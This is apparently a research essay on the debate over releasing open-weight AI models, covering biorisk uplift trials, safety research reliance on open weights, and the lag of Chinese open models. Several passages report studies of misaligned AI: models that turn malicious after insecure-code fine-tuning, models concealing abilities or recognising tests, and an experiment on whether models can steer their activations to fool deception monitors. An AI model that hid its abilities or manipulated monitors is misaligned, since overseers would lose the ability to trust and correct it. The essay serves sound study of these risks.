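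OpenAI expected to reach a similar point soon. In June 2025 its head of safety systems said that some successors of o3 would probably reach the company's high-risk level for biology (Fortune, 2025). In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company said it was not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong safeguards should be.

Both companies were relying on filters, monitoring and the power to close accounts, which only the operator of a closed model can use dependably. OpenAI faced this problem that August, when it published the weights of gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, to estimate what a capable attacker might achieve. They fine-tuned it on biological tasks with web browsing, and separately on hacking. Even then, it did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its high-risk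 level. In biology it did slightly better than existing open models, but OpenAI judged the difference too small to prevent release.

This was close to what Seger and her co-authors had asked for in 2023, a serious risk assessment that included hostile fine-tuning. It also answered the objection to RAND's exercise, because it measured a model without working safeguards. But the reassurance depended on treating o3 as the benchmark for acceptable risk, and o3 had just outscored the virologists. Comparing the model with other open models also did nothing to prevent small increases in risk from accumulating across releases.

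### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of how well people could do practical laboratory work, whereas most earlier public trials had tested what people could write down. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on a series of tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus, using harmless substitutes. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that usually block dangerous exchanges.

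Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models therefore did not help on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

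The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, and the trial's nine successes are too few to show whether models helped or hindered novices.

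Hong and colleagues calculated how often a trial like theirs would detect a real effect. If models doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If models tripled the odds, the chance would have been about 75%. The lack of a significant difference in the trial therefore doesn't show that models make no difference.

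Other measures from the same trial favoured the models. People with models did better on four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a single analysis and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Because they did not plan this analysis in advance, it gives reason to suspect a modest benefit but does not prove one. It is also evidence against a very large effect for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

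The trial may also have understated what a determined attacker could do. Many participants used the models clumsily, and two-fifths never uploaded a photograph of their work for advice. On the other hand, participants had an easier job than a real attacker would, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not require anyone to combine them into a complete project.

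Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from the same month, describes a study of 10 people without scientific backgrounds and 47 with scientific and programming experience. They worked on eight sets of problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval roughly 2.6 to 6.9). Models clearly helped novices answer hard biology questions. The main difference between the alarming studies and the reassuring ones is how much of that help carries over to laboratory work.

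The dispute is about whether a novice in a laboratory can do more with an open model whose safeguards have been removed than a similar novice can with only the internet. None of the four best-known human studies tested this.

| Study | Open model | Safeguards removed | Internet-only group | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | Yes | In one of two versions | No | No |
| Mouton and colleagues | Models not named | No | Yes | No |
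| OpenAI, GPT-4 trial | No | For experts only | Yes | No |
| Hong and colleagues | No | Safety classifiers off | Yes | Yes |

### How long a reassuring result lasts

RAND and OpenAI tested models from 2023. Mouton and colleagues said they had not measured how far those models were from being useful to an attacker. Finding that a model falls short doesn't show whether later ones will too.

Hong and colleagues' result applies for a little longer to open-weight models than to closed ones. If open models lag closed ones by 6 to 12 months, the range Stephen Casper and his co-authors cited, they would have matched the closed models in the trial between the end of 2025 and the summer of 2026. The trial was therefore a fair guide to open models when it appeared in February 2026. By the end of that year, the best open models would have been comparable to closed models released after the trial ended.

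The studies do justify criticizing some of the 2023 warnings. People cited uncontrolled experiments as if they had measured an increase in risk, and the first controlled trials found little or none. But Seger and her co-authors made a claim about later models, so trials of earlier models could not refute it.

### Did opinion follow the evidence?

The order of events in 2024 fits this explanation fairly well. The two reassuring trials appeared in January, and Kapoor and colleagues cited both in support of their argument. In July, NTIA declined to recommend restrictions. The consensus on marginal risk had formed by January 2025, too early for Chinese competition or the change of president to explain it.

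Most of the people who cited the trials had not changed sides. Several of Kapoor's co-authors had already raised the marginal-risk objection in 2023, and NTIA, a government agency, had no earlier campaign to abandon. Within the safety community, the main concession came before the trials. In the LessWrong discussion of *Propaganda or Science*, several commenters agreed that existing models did not seem very useful to bioterrorists, and some added that future ones probably would be. One complained that critics kept attributing to the community a belief about current systems that "nobody serious" held. People who think this way have little reason to relax when a trial finds a current system harmless.

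One participant in the same wider debate reported becoming much less certain that language models would remove the main obstacles to bioterrorism. This person was persuaded by an argument about practical barriers, not a measurement of uplift. Such examples of people softening because of evidence are scarce.

Some prominent biosecurity specialists did not soften, although they knew the studies best and should have been the first to do so. In November 2024, ten months after RAND's reassuring result, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) called for stronger precautions, and RAND later posted the article on its own website. Richard Moulange, who had worked on Seger's 2023 report, was still looking ahead to more capable systems in 2026. He told Transformer, for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that he expected people to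 send biological questions to AI agents, which would run specialised biology software to answer them. Most of that software is open-source and has no safeguards.

The explanation fits the period after the spring of 2025 worst. By then the evidence was becoming less reassuring, and the companies with the most direct access to it responded by tightening their safeguards. If opinion about open weights had followed the same evidence, opposition to releasing them should have grown. Some individuals did continue to warn of the danger. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, estimated in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* that open models able to give amateurs significant help would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. But hardly anyone campaigned against releases, and Anthropic's 2026 warning about GLM-5.3 was about cyberattacks.

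Hong and colleagues' trial might have calmed some people in 2026, since many would have seen only the headline result. But Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who explained their restraint more fully than most, did not rely on it. The trials may still have affected advocates and officials indirectly. After January 2024, anyone who wanted a law against open weights had to base the case on future models, while critics could cite two controlled studies of existing ones.

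## Did safety researchers come to depend on open models?

Much safety research is impossible without open weights. In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors expected interpretability to gain little at first from opening the largest models, because its methods were immature. Researchers have since done far more work on open models. That could have softened their views by giving them either a good reason to value openness or a personal interest in it.

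### What a programming interface leaves out

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examined 258 papers that needed a model's weights and 137 that used closed models. Scientists with closed models almost only prompted them, sending inputs and studying the outputs. The papers that needed weights covered seven other kinds of use. Five of these, including compressing a model and combining it with another, are impossible without the weights. The other two, fine-tuning a model and examining its internals, matter most to safety researchers. Some companies offer limited forms of these through their interfaces, but most of the studies that did either still needed weights.

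A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns one set of numbers, called activations, into another. Anyone who holds the model's weights can read these numbers or change them partway through. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights consist of 8 billion numbers. The researchers gave the model the words "The truth is the" and set three of the thousands of neurons in one layer to 10. The model's next word was "lie". Nobody could run that test through an interface that returns only text.

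Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into a larger number of more specific parts, called features. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026), researchers started from a list of 4,096 activations, h, and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features:

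z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ẑ = the 128 largest values in z, with the rest set to zero

ĥ = W₂ẑ + b₂

The first line expands the activations into 16,384 values and replaces any negative ones with zero. The second keeps at most 128 of them, fewer than 1%. The third approximates the original activations from those few. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to bring ĥ as close as possible to h. Since so few features can be active at once, each tends to stand for something fairly specific, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it.

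This training took 28 minutes on one graphics processor, and collecting the activations took about 15 hours on four. A student with the weights could do this. Seger and her co-authors were describing a different situation in 2023.

Fine-tuning research depended less clearly on open models. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code without telling the user, and found that the models then gave malicious advice and said that humans should be enslaved. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, a closed model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open one from China's Alibaba. OpenAI's fine-tuning service was enough to discover the problem, but outsiders could look inside only Qwen for the cause. Other experiments need more control over the model from the start. MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, lists a project by Boyd Kane and colleagues that trains only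 3–15% of a model's parameters, which the researchers choose, to reveal bad tendencies that ordinary tests miss.

Open weights also let other scientists rerun an experiment on exactly the same model. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) checked 74,029 papers on language processing. About a third of those that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had used a version that the company had shut down by June 2026. In 1,348 papers, every such model had been shut down. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model indefinitely, though the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concedes that weights alone aren't enough to repeat the model's training.

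### An experiment on ten open models

Some developers hope to catch a deceptive model with a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations and scores them for signs of deception. The method assumes that a model can't control its own activations. Davide Baldelli and colleagues tested this assumption in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), which MATS lists among its fellows' work. They used ten open models from five families, each with 9 to 32 billion parameters.

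Researchers asked models to write sentences that would raise or lower a score computed from the models' own activations. They showed each model its score after every turn, much as a neurofeedback patient watches a display of brain activity. Some models changed the score by a large amount.

That could simply be because a model learns which sentences score well, as an outsider could. To test this, the researchers had a second model write the sentences while they continued to score the original model's activations. The original models did no better than a second model of similar ability.

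But a model might still control its activations while reading a sentence, whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers inserted the same fixed sentence as the model's reply at every turn, so that the model couldn't choose its words, and still asked it to raise or lower the score. Three of the ten models showed small but consistent effects.

Finally, to test the case that matters for safety, Baldelli and colleagues had models repeat sentences that a monitor would flag, such as a deceptive answer, and asked them to change the monitor's score. No model learned to lower the score, though one could raise it. The team concluded that this kind of control might not yet threaten monitors, but that researchers should keep testing for it as models change.

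The researchers needed weights for the fixed-sentence test because the text was identical whatever the model did, so text alone would have given them no result. But all ten models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the experiment can't show whether a stronger model could fool a monitor.

### How many researchers rely on open models?

There appears to be no published count of the models used in safety papers. The closest figures cover language research as a whole. Dong and colleagues found that 54% of papers since 2023 used an open-weight language model and 48% used a closed one from the three largest providers, and many used both. The median open model had 8 billion parameters. Meta's models appeared in 15,126 papers, Alibaba's in 8,788, Google's in 4,372 and DeepSeek's in 3,815.

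Those totals cover several years, so they understate the recent rise of Chinese models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, identified 157,446 papers across the sciences that used language models. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used more than one family of models, 62% included Qwen, 41% Llama, 26% DeepSeek and 15% Google's Gemma. Much of Qwen's lead came from researchers in China. After adjusting for other differences, 37% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, compared with 9% of those with no visible link to China. Qwen's overall popularity is therefore weak evidence of what safety researchers in Britain or America use.

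Safety research has grown quickly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports 101 safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 999 in 2026, before the last of that year's conferences. Interpretability was the largest field, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019. The count doesn't record which models the papers used, but an outsider who wants to examine a modern language model's internals has to use an open model or train one.

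The table gives more direct, though rough, evidence from a single programme. It covers eight consecutive projects from MATS's published list, classified by their abstracts.

| Project, with its 2026 date | Needs weights? | Stated size |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding a model for breaking its rules, 11 November | Yes, for training | 20 billion |
| Sharing wealth when AI replaces labour, 9 November | No, an essay | None |
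| Identifying the model behind a cyberattack, 9 November | No, behaviour only | None |
| Detecting AI training from electricity use, 19 October | No | None |
| Building models that withhold what they know, 19 October | Yes, for training | Not stated |
| Protecting private medical records, 15 October | Yes, for training | Not stated |
| Forecasting AI-enabled terrorism, 15 October | No, policy analysis | None |
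| Neurofeedback, 14 October | Yes, to read activations | 9–32 billion |

Four of the eight projects needed access to model weights, including four of the five that studied how language models behave. Eight projects are too few for a reliable percentage, and the result might differ in another month. The programme still matters because it led more of the conference papers on safety than any other organisation counted.

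Researchers connected to closed developers use open models too. Anthropic tells applicants to its fellowship that they will "primarily use external infrastructure", such as open-source models and public interfaces. According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and one group built and released a tool that traces the steps a model takes towards an answer. Anthropic's own staff sometimes use open models as well. The company's *Automated Alignment Researchers* compared AI agents with two human researchers at getting a weak model to teach a stronger one. Both models were versions of Qwen, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters.

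These examples show that even a company with its own leading model, which gains commercially if people prefer closed models, finds open ones useful. They don't show what share of company research uses open models. Closed developers also frequently adopt techniques that others worked out on open models, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

### Do researchers need the largest models?

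Almost everything in the last few paragraphs concerns small models, while the dispute over publication is mostly about large ones. In his post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Ryan Greenblatt counted help for safety research among the main benefits of publishing even quite dangerous models. A commenter objected in 2025 that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's R1 and V3, the strongest open models of the time, and had instead used versions with 8 or 32 billion parameters.

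If that is right, the research argument supports less than it seems to, because a developer could preserve most of the scientific value by publishing its small models and withholding its largest one. The commenter added that small models would become capable of helping bioterrorists somewhat later than large ones. Developers could also remove biology from a small model's training data at little commercial cost, because customers who want that knowledge prefer a large model.

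A reply in the same discussion pointed out that people did use Llama 70B, and predicted that they would move to somewhat bigger models. By 2026 this was partly true. In Dong and colleagues' count, 70 billion parameters was the third most common size of open model, with 4,605 papers, well behind 7 billion (12,198) and 8 billion (8,826). None of the ten most common sizes exceeded 72 billion. Those figures include earlier years, but individual papers from 2026 look similar. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) took the newest release from each of several open families and used the largest model that would fit on one processor. The biggest had 27 billion parameters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

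DeepSeek's appearance in a quarter of multi-family papers is weaker evidence against the objection than it looks. Researchers can prompt a very large model on someone else's servers without handling its weights, and the DeepSeek name also covers much smaller models.

The obstacle is partly money. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory, or at least 14 processors with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 an hour per processor, roughly the rental price Seger and her co-authors used in 2023, that costs $28 an hour. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for computing, enough for about 22 days of continuous use. These fellows could therefore afford to study such a model for a while, but many university researchers could not. Both groups would also have to split the model across many machines and adapt their experiments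 to match. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think this extra engineering helps explain why researchers had stayed with weak models even after better ones became available. In their survey of 184 interpretability papers, 61% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on a general-knowledge test where guessing gives 25%.

The same difficulties affect attackers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that the largest open models mainly increase the risk from well-resourced groups, because the models take so much computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune. That slightly weakens the case for withholding them, but it isn't a benefit to research.

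Whether researchers *should* use larger models is a separate question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that larger models in several open families are better at recognising when somebody is testing them. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the test doesn't show how it behaves otherwise. Small models may give little warning of this. However, *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* makes a case for doing as much safety work as possible on very small models, since researchers can run many more experiments for the same money. Developers already improve large models partly by testing ideas on small ones. That works when the behaviour changes predictably with size, but nobody can be sure that deception does.

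So the objection largely held in 2026 for work that examines or retrains a model. Researchers used bigger models than before, but most of their gains still came from models that a single processor or a small cluster could run. This won't necessarily make the benefit safe, because small models are improving too, and one with 32 billion parameters may eventually reach a threshold that only the largest models could reach in 2025.

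Researchers' reliance on the same few models also carries a risk. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, warned that results from the many academic experiments on Qwen might not hold for other models. Open weights make a result easy to reproduce on the original model, but reproducing it there doesn't show that it is generally true.

### Could companies offer access instead?

A closed developer could let outsiders do much of this work without publishing its weights, by offering a service like the one Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built for open models that are too big for most laboratories to run. A researcher writes a short set of instructions, such as setting three neurons to 10 and saving the output, and software sends them to a server that already holds the model. The server carries them out between the model's steps and returns only the values the researcher asked for. Many people can share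 one copy of the model, which cuts the cost, and the system can also handle some kinds of training.

Miller and colleagues note that companies can protect their revenue and stay competitive by limiting access to their models, because the more a customer can see and control, the more intellectual property the company exposes. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) did call for secure access for independent evaluators, in a statement of research priorities whose more than 100 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But that call doesn't oblige companies to provide access, and Anthropic's instructions to its own fellows suggest that outsiders could count on little deep access.

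Good access to closed models would be better than open weights in one respect, because researchers could study the most capable models directly instead of open ones that lag behind them. That would be a large gain for research on the problems that worry people most, such as a model concealing its abilities.

Access would not fully replace open weights, though. A company could still retire a model, making experiments on it impossible to repeat, unless it promised to keep a working copy. It would also decide who got access, and it could reasonably refuse some experiments, such as training its best model to be dangerous, which anyone holding the weights could run without permission. Greenblatt wrote that better access would make the benefits of open weights "substantially lower", which seems about right. Most of the technical need for open weights would go, but researchers would still depend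 on the goodwill of the companies they were investigating.

### A good reason or a biased one?

A safety researcher who relies on open models could easily have a good reason to favour openness and also be biased towards it. The reason is good if the research is useful and needs the weights. The researcher is biased if relying on open models leads them to see less danger in those models than the evidence warrants.

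People who warn about open models can also be suspected of self-interest. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post dismissed much of AI safety as self-serving because those people include employees with large stakes in companies that sell closed models. An interest is a reason to check someone's argument more carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. It also doesn't reliably predict what people will say. For example, Anthropic's staff use Qwen, but the company still warned about GLM-5.3.

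Asking researchers about benefits and harms separately could help distinguish bias from a justified change of view. The usefulness of open weights for interpretability should raise a researcher's estimate of the benefits, but it doesn't affect whether a novice could use the same model to make a virus. If researchers who need weights consistently gave lower estimates of that danger than equally well-informed colleagues who don't, the weights' research value could not justify the difference. Greenblatt, though only one example, doesn't fit the pattern of bias, because he valued open models for safety research and still expected dangerous ones to cause a great many deaths.

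If a survey found that researchers who work on open models worry less about misuse, that wouldn't show that dependence had changed their views, because people who were never worried may be more likely to choose that work. Following the same people over time would help. A better test would be for a fellowship to assign deep access to a closed model by lottery and ask all fellows to estimate the benefits and harms of open weights before and after. If access lowered their estimates of the benefits but didn't change their estimates of the harms, they were probably responding to a reason, since they now had less need for open models. If access also raised their estimates of the harms, dependence had probably been affecting their judgment. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

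An easier test is to compare how people treat large and small models. Someone who supports openness for the sake of research should support it most strongly for the models researchers use. Interpretability work on an 8-billion-parameter model is a weak reason to publish one with several hundred billion, and people who cite it either expect future tools to work on larger models or are using a convenient argument.

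Reliance on open models fits the timing of the softening and people's stated reasons for it fairly well. Research using open models grew gradually, and both Greenblatt and Stephen Casper named it as a benefit. Reliance fits less well with who softened. In 2026 only 150 of the 954 conference safety papers with available text had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders that *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* tracked, so much of the growth came from people who may never have opposed open weights. Interpretability researchers were also already using open models in 2023, when opposition was at its height. Reliance can help explain why people began to speak more warmly about the benefits of open weights, but not why Scott Alexander or Daniel Kokotajlo held back from opposing them, since neither gave research as his main reason.

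## Did Chinese releases make restraint pointless?

Researchers who study open models have a reason to value them. Since 2025, Chinese releases have given people a separate reason to stop opposing open models, because opposition may achieve nothing. If an American company keeps a dangerous model's weights private but a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model a few months later, people who want to misuse one only have to wait.

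### What a delay is worth

On this argument, withholding a model prevents only the harm that people would have done with it before a substitute appeared:

harm avoided = h × D

Withholding a model prevents h × D of harm, where h is the harm per month and D is the delay in months before a substitute appears. Suppose misuse of a model would cause $30 million of harm a month. If a substitute would appear after 12 months, withholding the model prevents $360 million of harm. If it would appear after 4 months, withholding prevents $120 million.

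The smaller gain isn't yet a reason to publish. Withholding the model also deprives people of its benefits, b, for the same number of months. If those are worth $20 million a month, the net gain is (h − b) × D, or $120 million for the long delay and $40 million for the short one. A shorter delay shrinks the gain but can't turn it into a loss. Restraint becomes pointless only if it has a cost that doesn't shrink with the delay, such as the effort of passing a law. With a fixed cost of $60 million, the 12-month delay is still worth $60 million, while the 4-month delay loses $20 million. Chinese releases therefore weaken the case for legislation and campaigns more than the case for a company simply waiting.

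The calculation leaves out what defenders do in the meantime. If four months of warning let them halve the damage from then on, withholding would keep saving $15 million a month after the substitute arrived. After eight months, these savings would equal the original $120 million.

It also assumes that a release affects only the model's own users. Rival developers can copy techniques from an open model, and other people can build on it. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train much smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen, a technique known as distillation. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an article by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reports that a version with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3% for R1. It did far worse than R1 on graduate-level science questions.

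One open release can bring the next one sooner. After DeepSeek released R1, the Chinese company Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason. If every developer publishes its models because it expects someone else to do so anyway, that expectation becomes partly self-fulfilling.

Nor does withholding delay everyone equally. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency may be able to steal weights, distil a closed model or buy access through intermediaries, while a small organisation defending its network usually can't. In Commey's model each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth q to a group, publication therefore adds

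q × e^(−λt)

to what that group could expect to have at that date. With Commey's illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. After one year, publication has added 0.39q for the attackers and 0.50q for the defenders. Opportunistic criminals, who have almost no other way to get such a model, gain nearly the whole of q.

Commey then compared four policies, from permanent control to almost unrestricted release, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent control was best in 25.3% of cases where sophisticated attackers found substitutes most slowly and in 12.9% where they found them fastest. It was best in 2.5% of cases with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% of those with the most. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Still, they suggest that a foreign government's access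 to a substitute is a weak reason to publish if opportunistic misusers would do a lot of damage.

### From R1 to GLM-5.3

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent model to work through a problem at length before answering. R1 performed about as well as o1 on several benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, scored it somewhat below o1 and found that a revised version matched o1 in May, 8.5 months after the preview. By their account, nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but the best open models of mid-2026 could do many of the coding tasks customers pay Anthropic for.

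Releases then came quickly. By August 2025 Alibaba had the highest-ranked open model on Chatbot Arena, a popular benchmark. In the first four months of 2026, Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and Z.ai published GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. GLM-5.2 followed in June. CAISI, the American government's testing centre for AI, judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

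Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July and released the weights soon afterwards. K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Moonshot's own tests but lost to Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which used the same base model as GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as attributing every gain to post-training, the further training done after the base model is finished.

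### Why estimates of the gap differ

According to Özcan and colleagues, Epoch AI found in 2024 that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. That July Nathan Lambert, who has built open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the gap had shrunk to perhaps 3–5 months, from an earlier 6–9 months that was debated.

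*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), looked only at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could attack simulated networks from start to finish. On one network with 32 steps, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. It treated the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests, and it thought it might have slightly underestimated the open models because it had not tuned its methods to them.

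| Released | Model | Estimated lag behind closed models | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months, coding and office tasks | Cloutier and colleagues |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months, short hacking tasks | AISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 3–5 months overall | Interconnects |

Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because developers can prepare for some benchmarks. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on the public ones but 8–10 months on the private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also suspected that Kimi K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical use, and in *On Kimi K3* he put it at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

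The lag in months also depends on how it is calculated from the scores. Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months for early 2026, or 8 points on its index of general ability. But the best closed models had been gaining 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). The two figures probably differ because an open model can match a fairly recent closed model when the best closed model has already jumped well ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from a different index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

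The answer also depends on whether we measure open models' lag from when a closed model is finished or from when it is released. Closed developers often hold a finished model back for months, and GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI research on software flaws, measured the lag from the first system to reach a given level, including systems the public could not use. On that measure, open models caught up at finding and confirming flaws within 10 to 14 months, figures the review treats as upper bounds. This longer period is the relevant one for defenders, provided that the developer tells them early what its model can do. For a company deciding whether to publish weights, the relevant period is the time until someone else would publish a substitute.

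The gap did not close steadily, either. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed developer makes an advance and the others then work out how to copy it. AISI cautioned that its result did not show whether open models would soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking, level with the closed models of early 2026, before those jumps. Zvi observed that the months had become "denser", because closed models now improved more in each one. A four-month lag in 2026 could therefore mean as large a difference in ability as a longer lag in 2024.

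In the counterfactual argument, 4 to 7 months is a reasonable value of D for hacking. There is no comparable figure here for biology, which drew the gravest warnings in 2023. AISI warned against applying its result to other abilities.

### Toner's case for adaptation

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner reached a related conclusion in 2025 without relying on China. She accepted that AI could soon make it much easier to release a new bioweapon or hack critical infrastructure, that some people would try, and that society could not reliably stop them. But she rejected the common conclusion in the safety community that the only answer was to stop models with these capabilities from spreading. Her main example of this view was *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building safeguards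 into models.

She objects that although developers spend more and more to train the best models, the cost of reaching any particular level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Governments can monitor the frontier because few organisations can afford to be there, but a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, becomes impossible to monitor as more people can afford a model that has it each year.

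Toner compares this with nuclear weapons. Governments can restrict uranium and enrichment plants because a bomb needs a lot of both. If the amount of uranium required kept falling, officials would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of it. She wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Epoch AI has since estimated that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the frontier's performance within a year. Trying to deny people access permanently would therefore become steadily more intrusive and less effective.

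Toner also criticised advocates of open source who stop at that point, because the danger remains. She proposed treating the time between a closed model gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available as an "adaptation buffer". In that time, governments and companies could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. She offered these as illustrations and said she was not an expert in either field.

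She saw two ways to lengthen the buffer. One was modest delay, and she said she valued the existing pattern of open equivalents appearing months or years after closed models. The other was forecasting dangerous abilities so that preparations could start before they arrived. She thought the warning was already clear enough to start preparing for models that help novices make known pathogens.

Her argument covers only misuse. She was much less hopeful that adaptation would work against loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to new tools in the hands of criminals and hostile states but none of living with machines more capable than themselves. She was also open to export controls on chips to limit how many organisations could build frontier models. She suspected that many supporters of nonproliferation feared AI takeover at least as much as terrorism but talked about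 terrorism because it sounded more respectable. When she pressed them, some wanted only a delay of a year or two, which was close to her own view.

Her point about cost is strong, and it would hold even if no Chinese company ever published another model. The practical weakness is time. Commey gives the probability that a chosen group of defenders will have its protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model's public release:

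P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. At Commey's illustrative values, defenders need just under five months on average, and a 12-month head start succeeds 70% of the time and a 4-month one 50%. If defenders need two years on average, the figures fall to 26% and 13%. Many software companies can issue a fix within a few months, but hospitals and power companies often take far longer to replace old systems, and several of the biological measures Toner lists, such as a universal flu vaccine, would take years. With gaps of 4 to 7 months, her strategy depends mostly on acting on forecasts.

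GLM-5.3 illustrates another risk she foresaw, that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation better at hacking. Since Z.ai got all the improvement from post-training, a well-funded group with a copy of GLM-5.2 might have achieved some of it too. Defenders would then have no buffer in which to prepare.

### Could somebody cut off the supply?

The claim that a substitute will appear anyway is a prediction about what a handful of Chinese companies will do. These companies depend to some extent on American technology, and their government could stop them from releasing their models.

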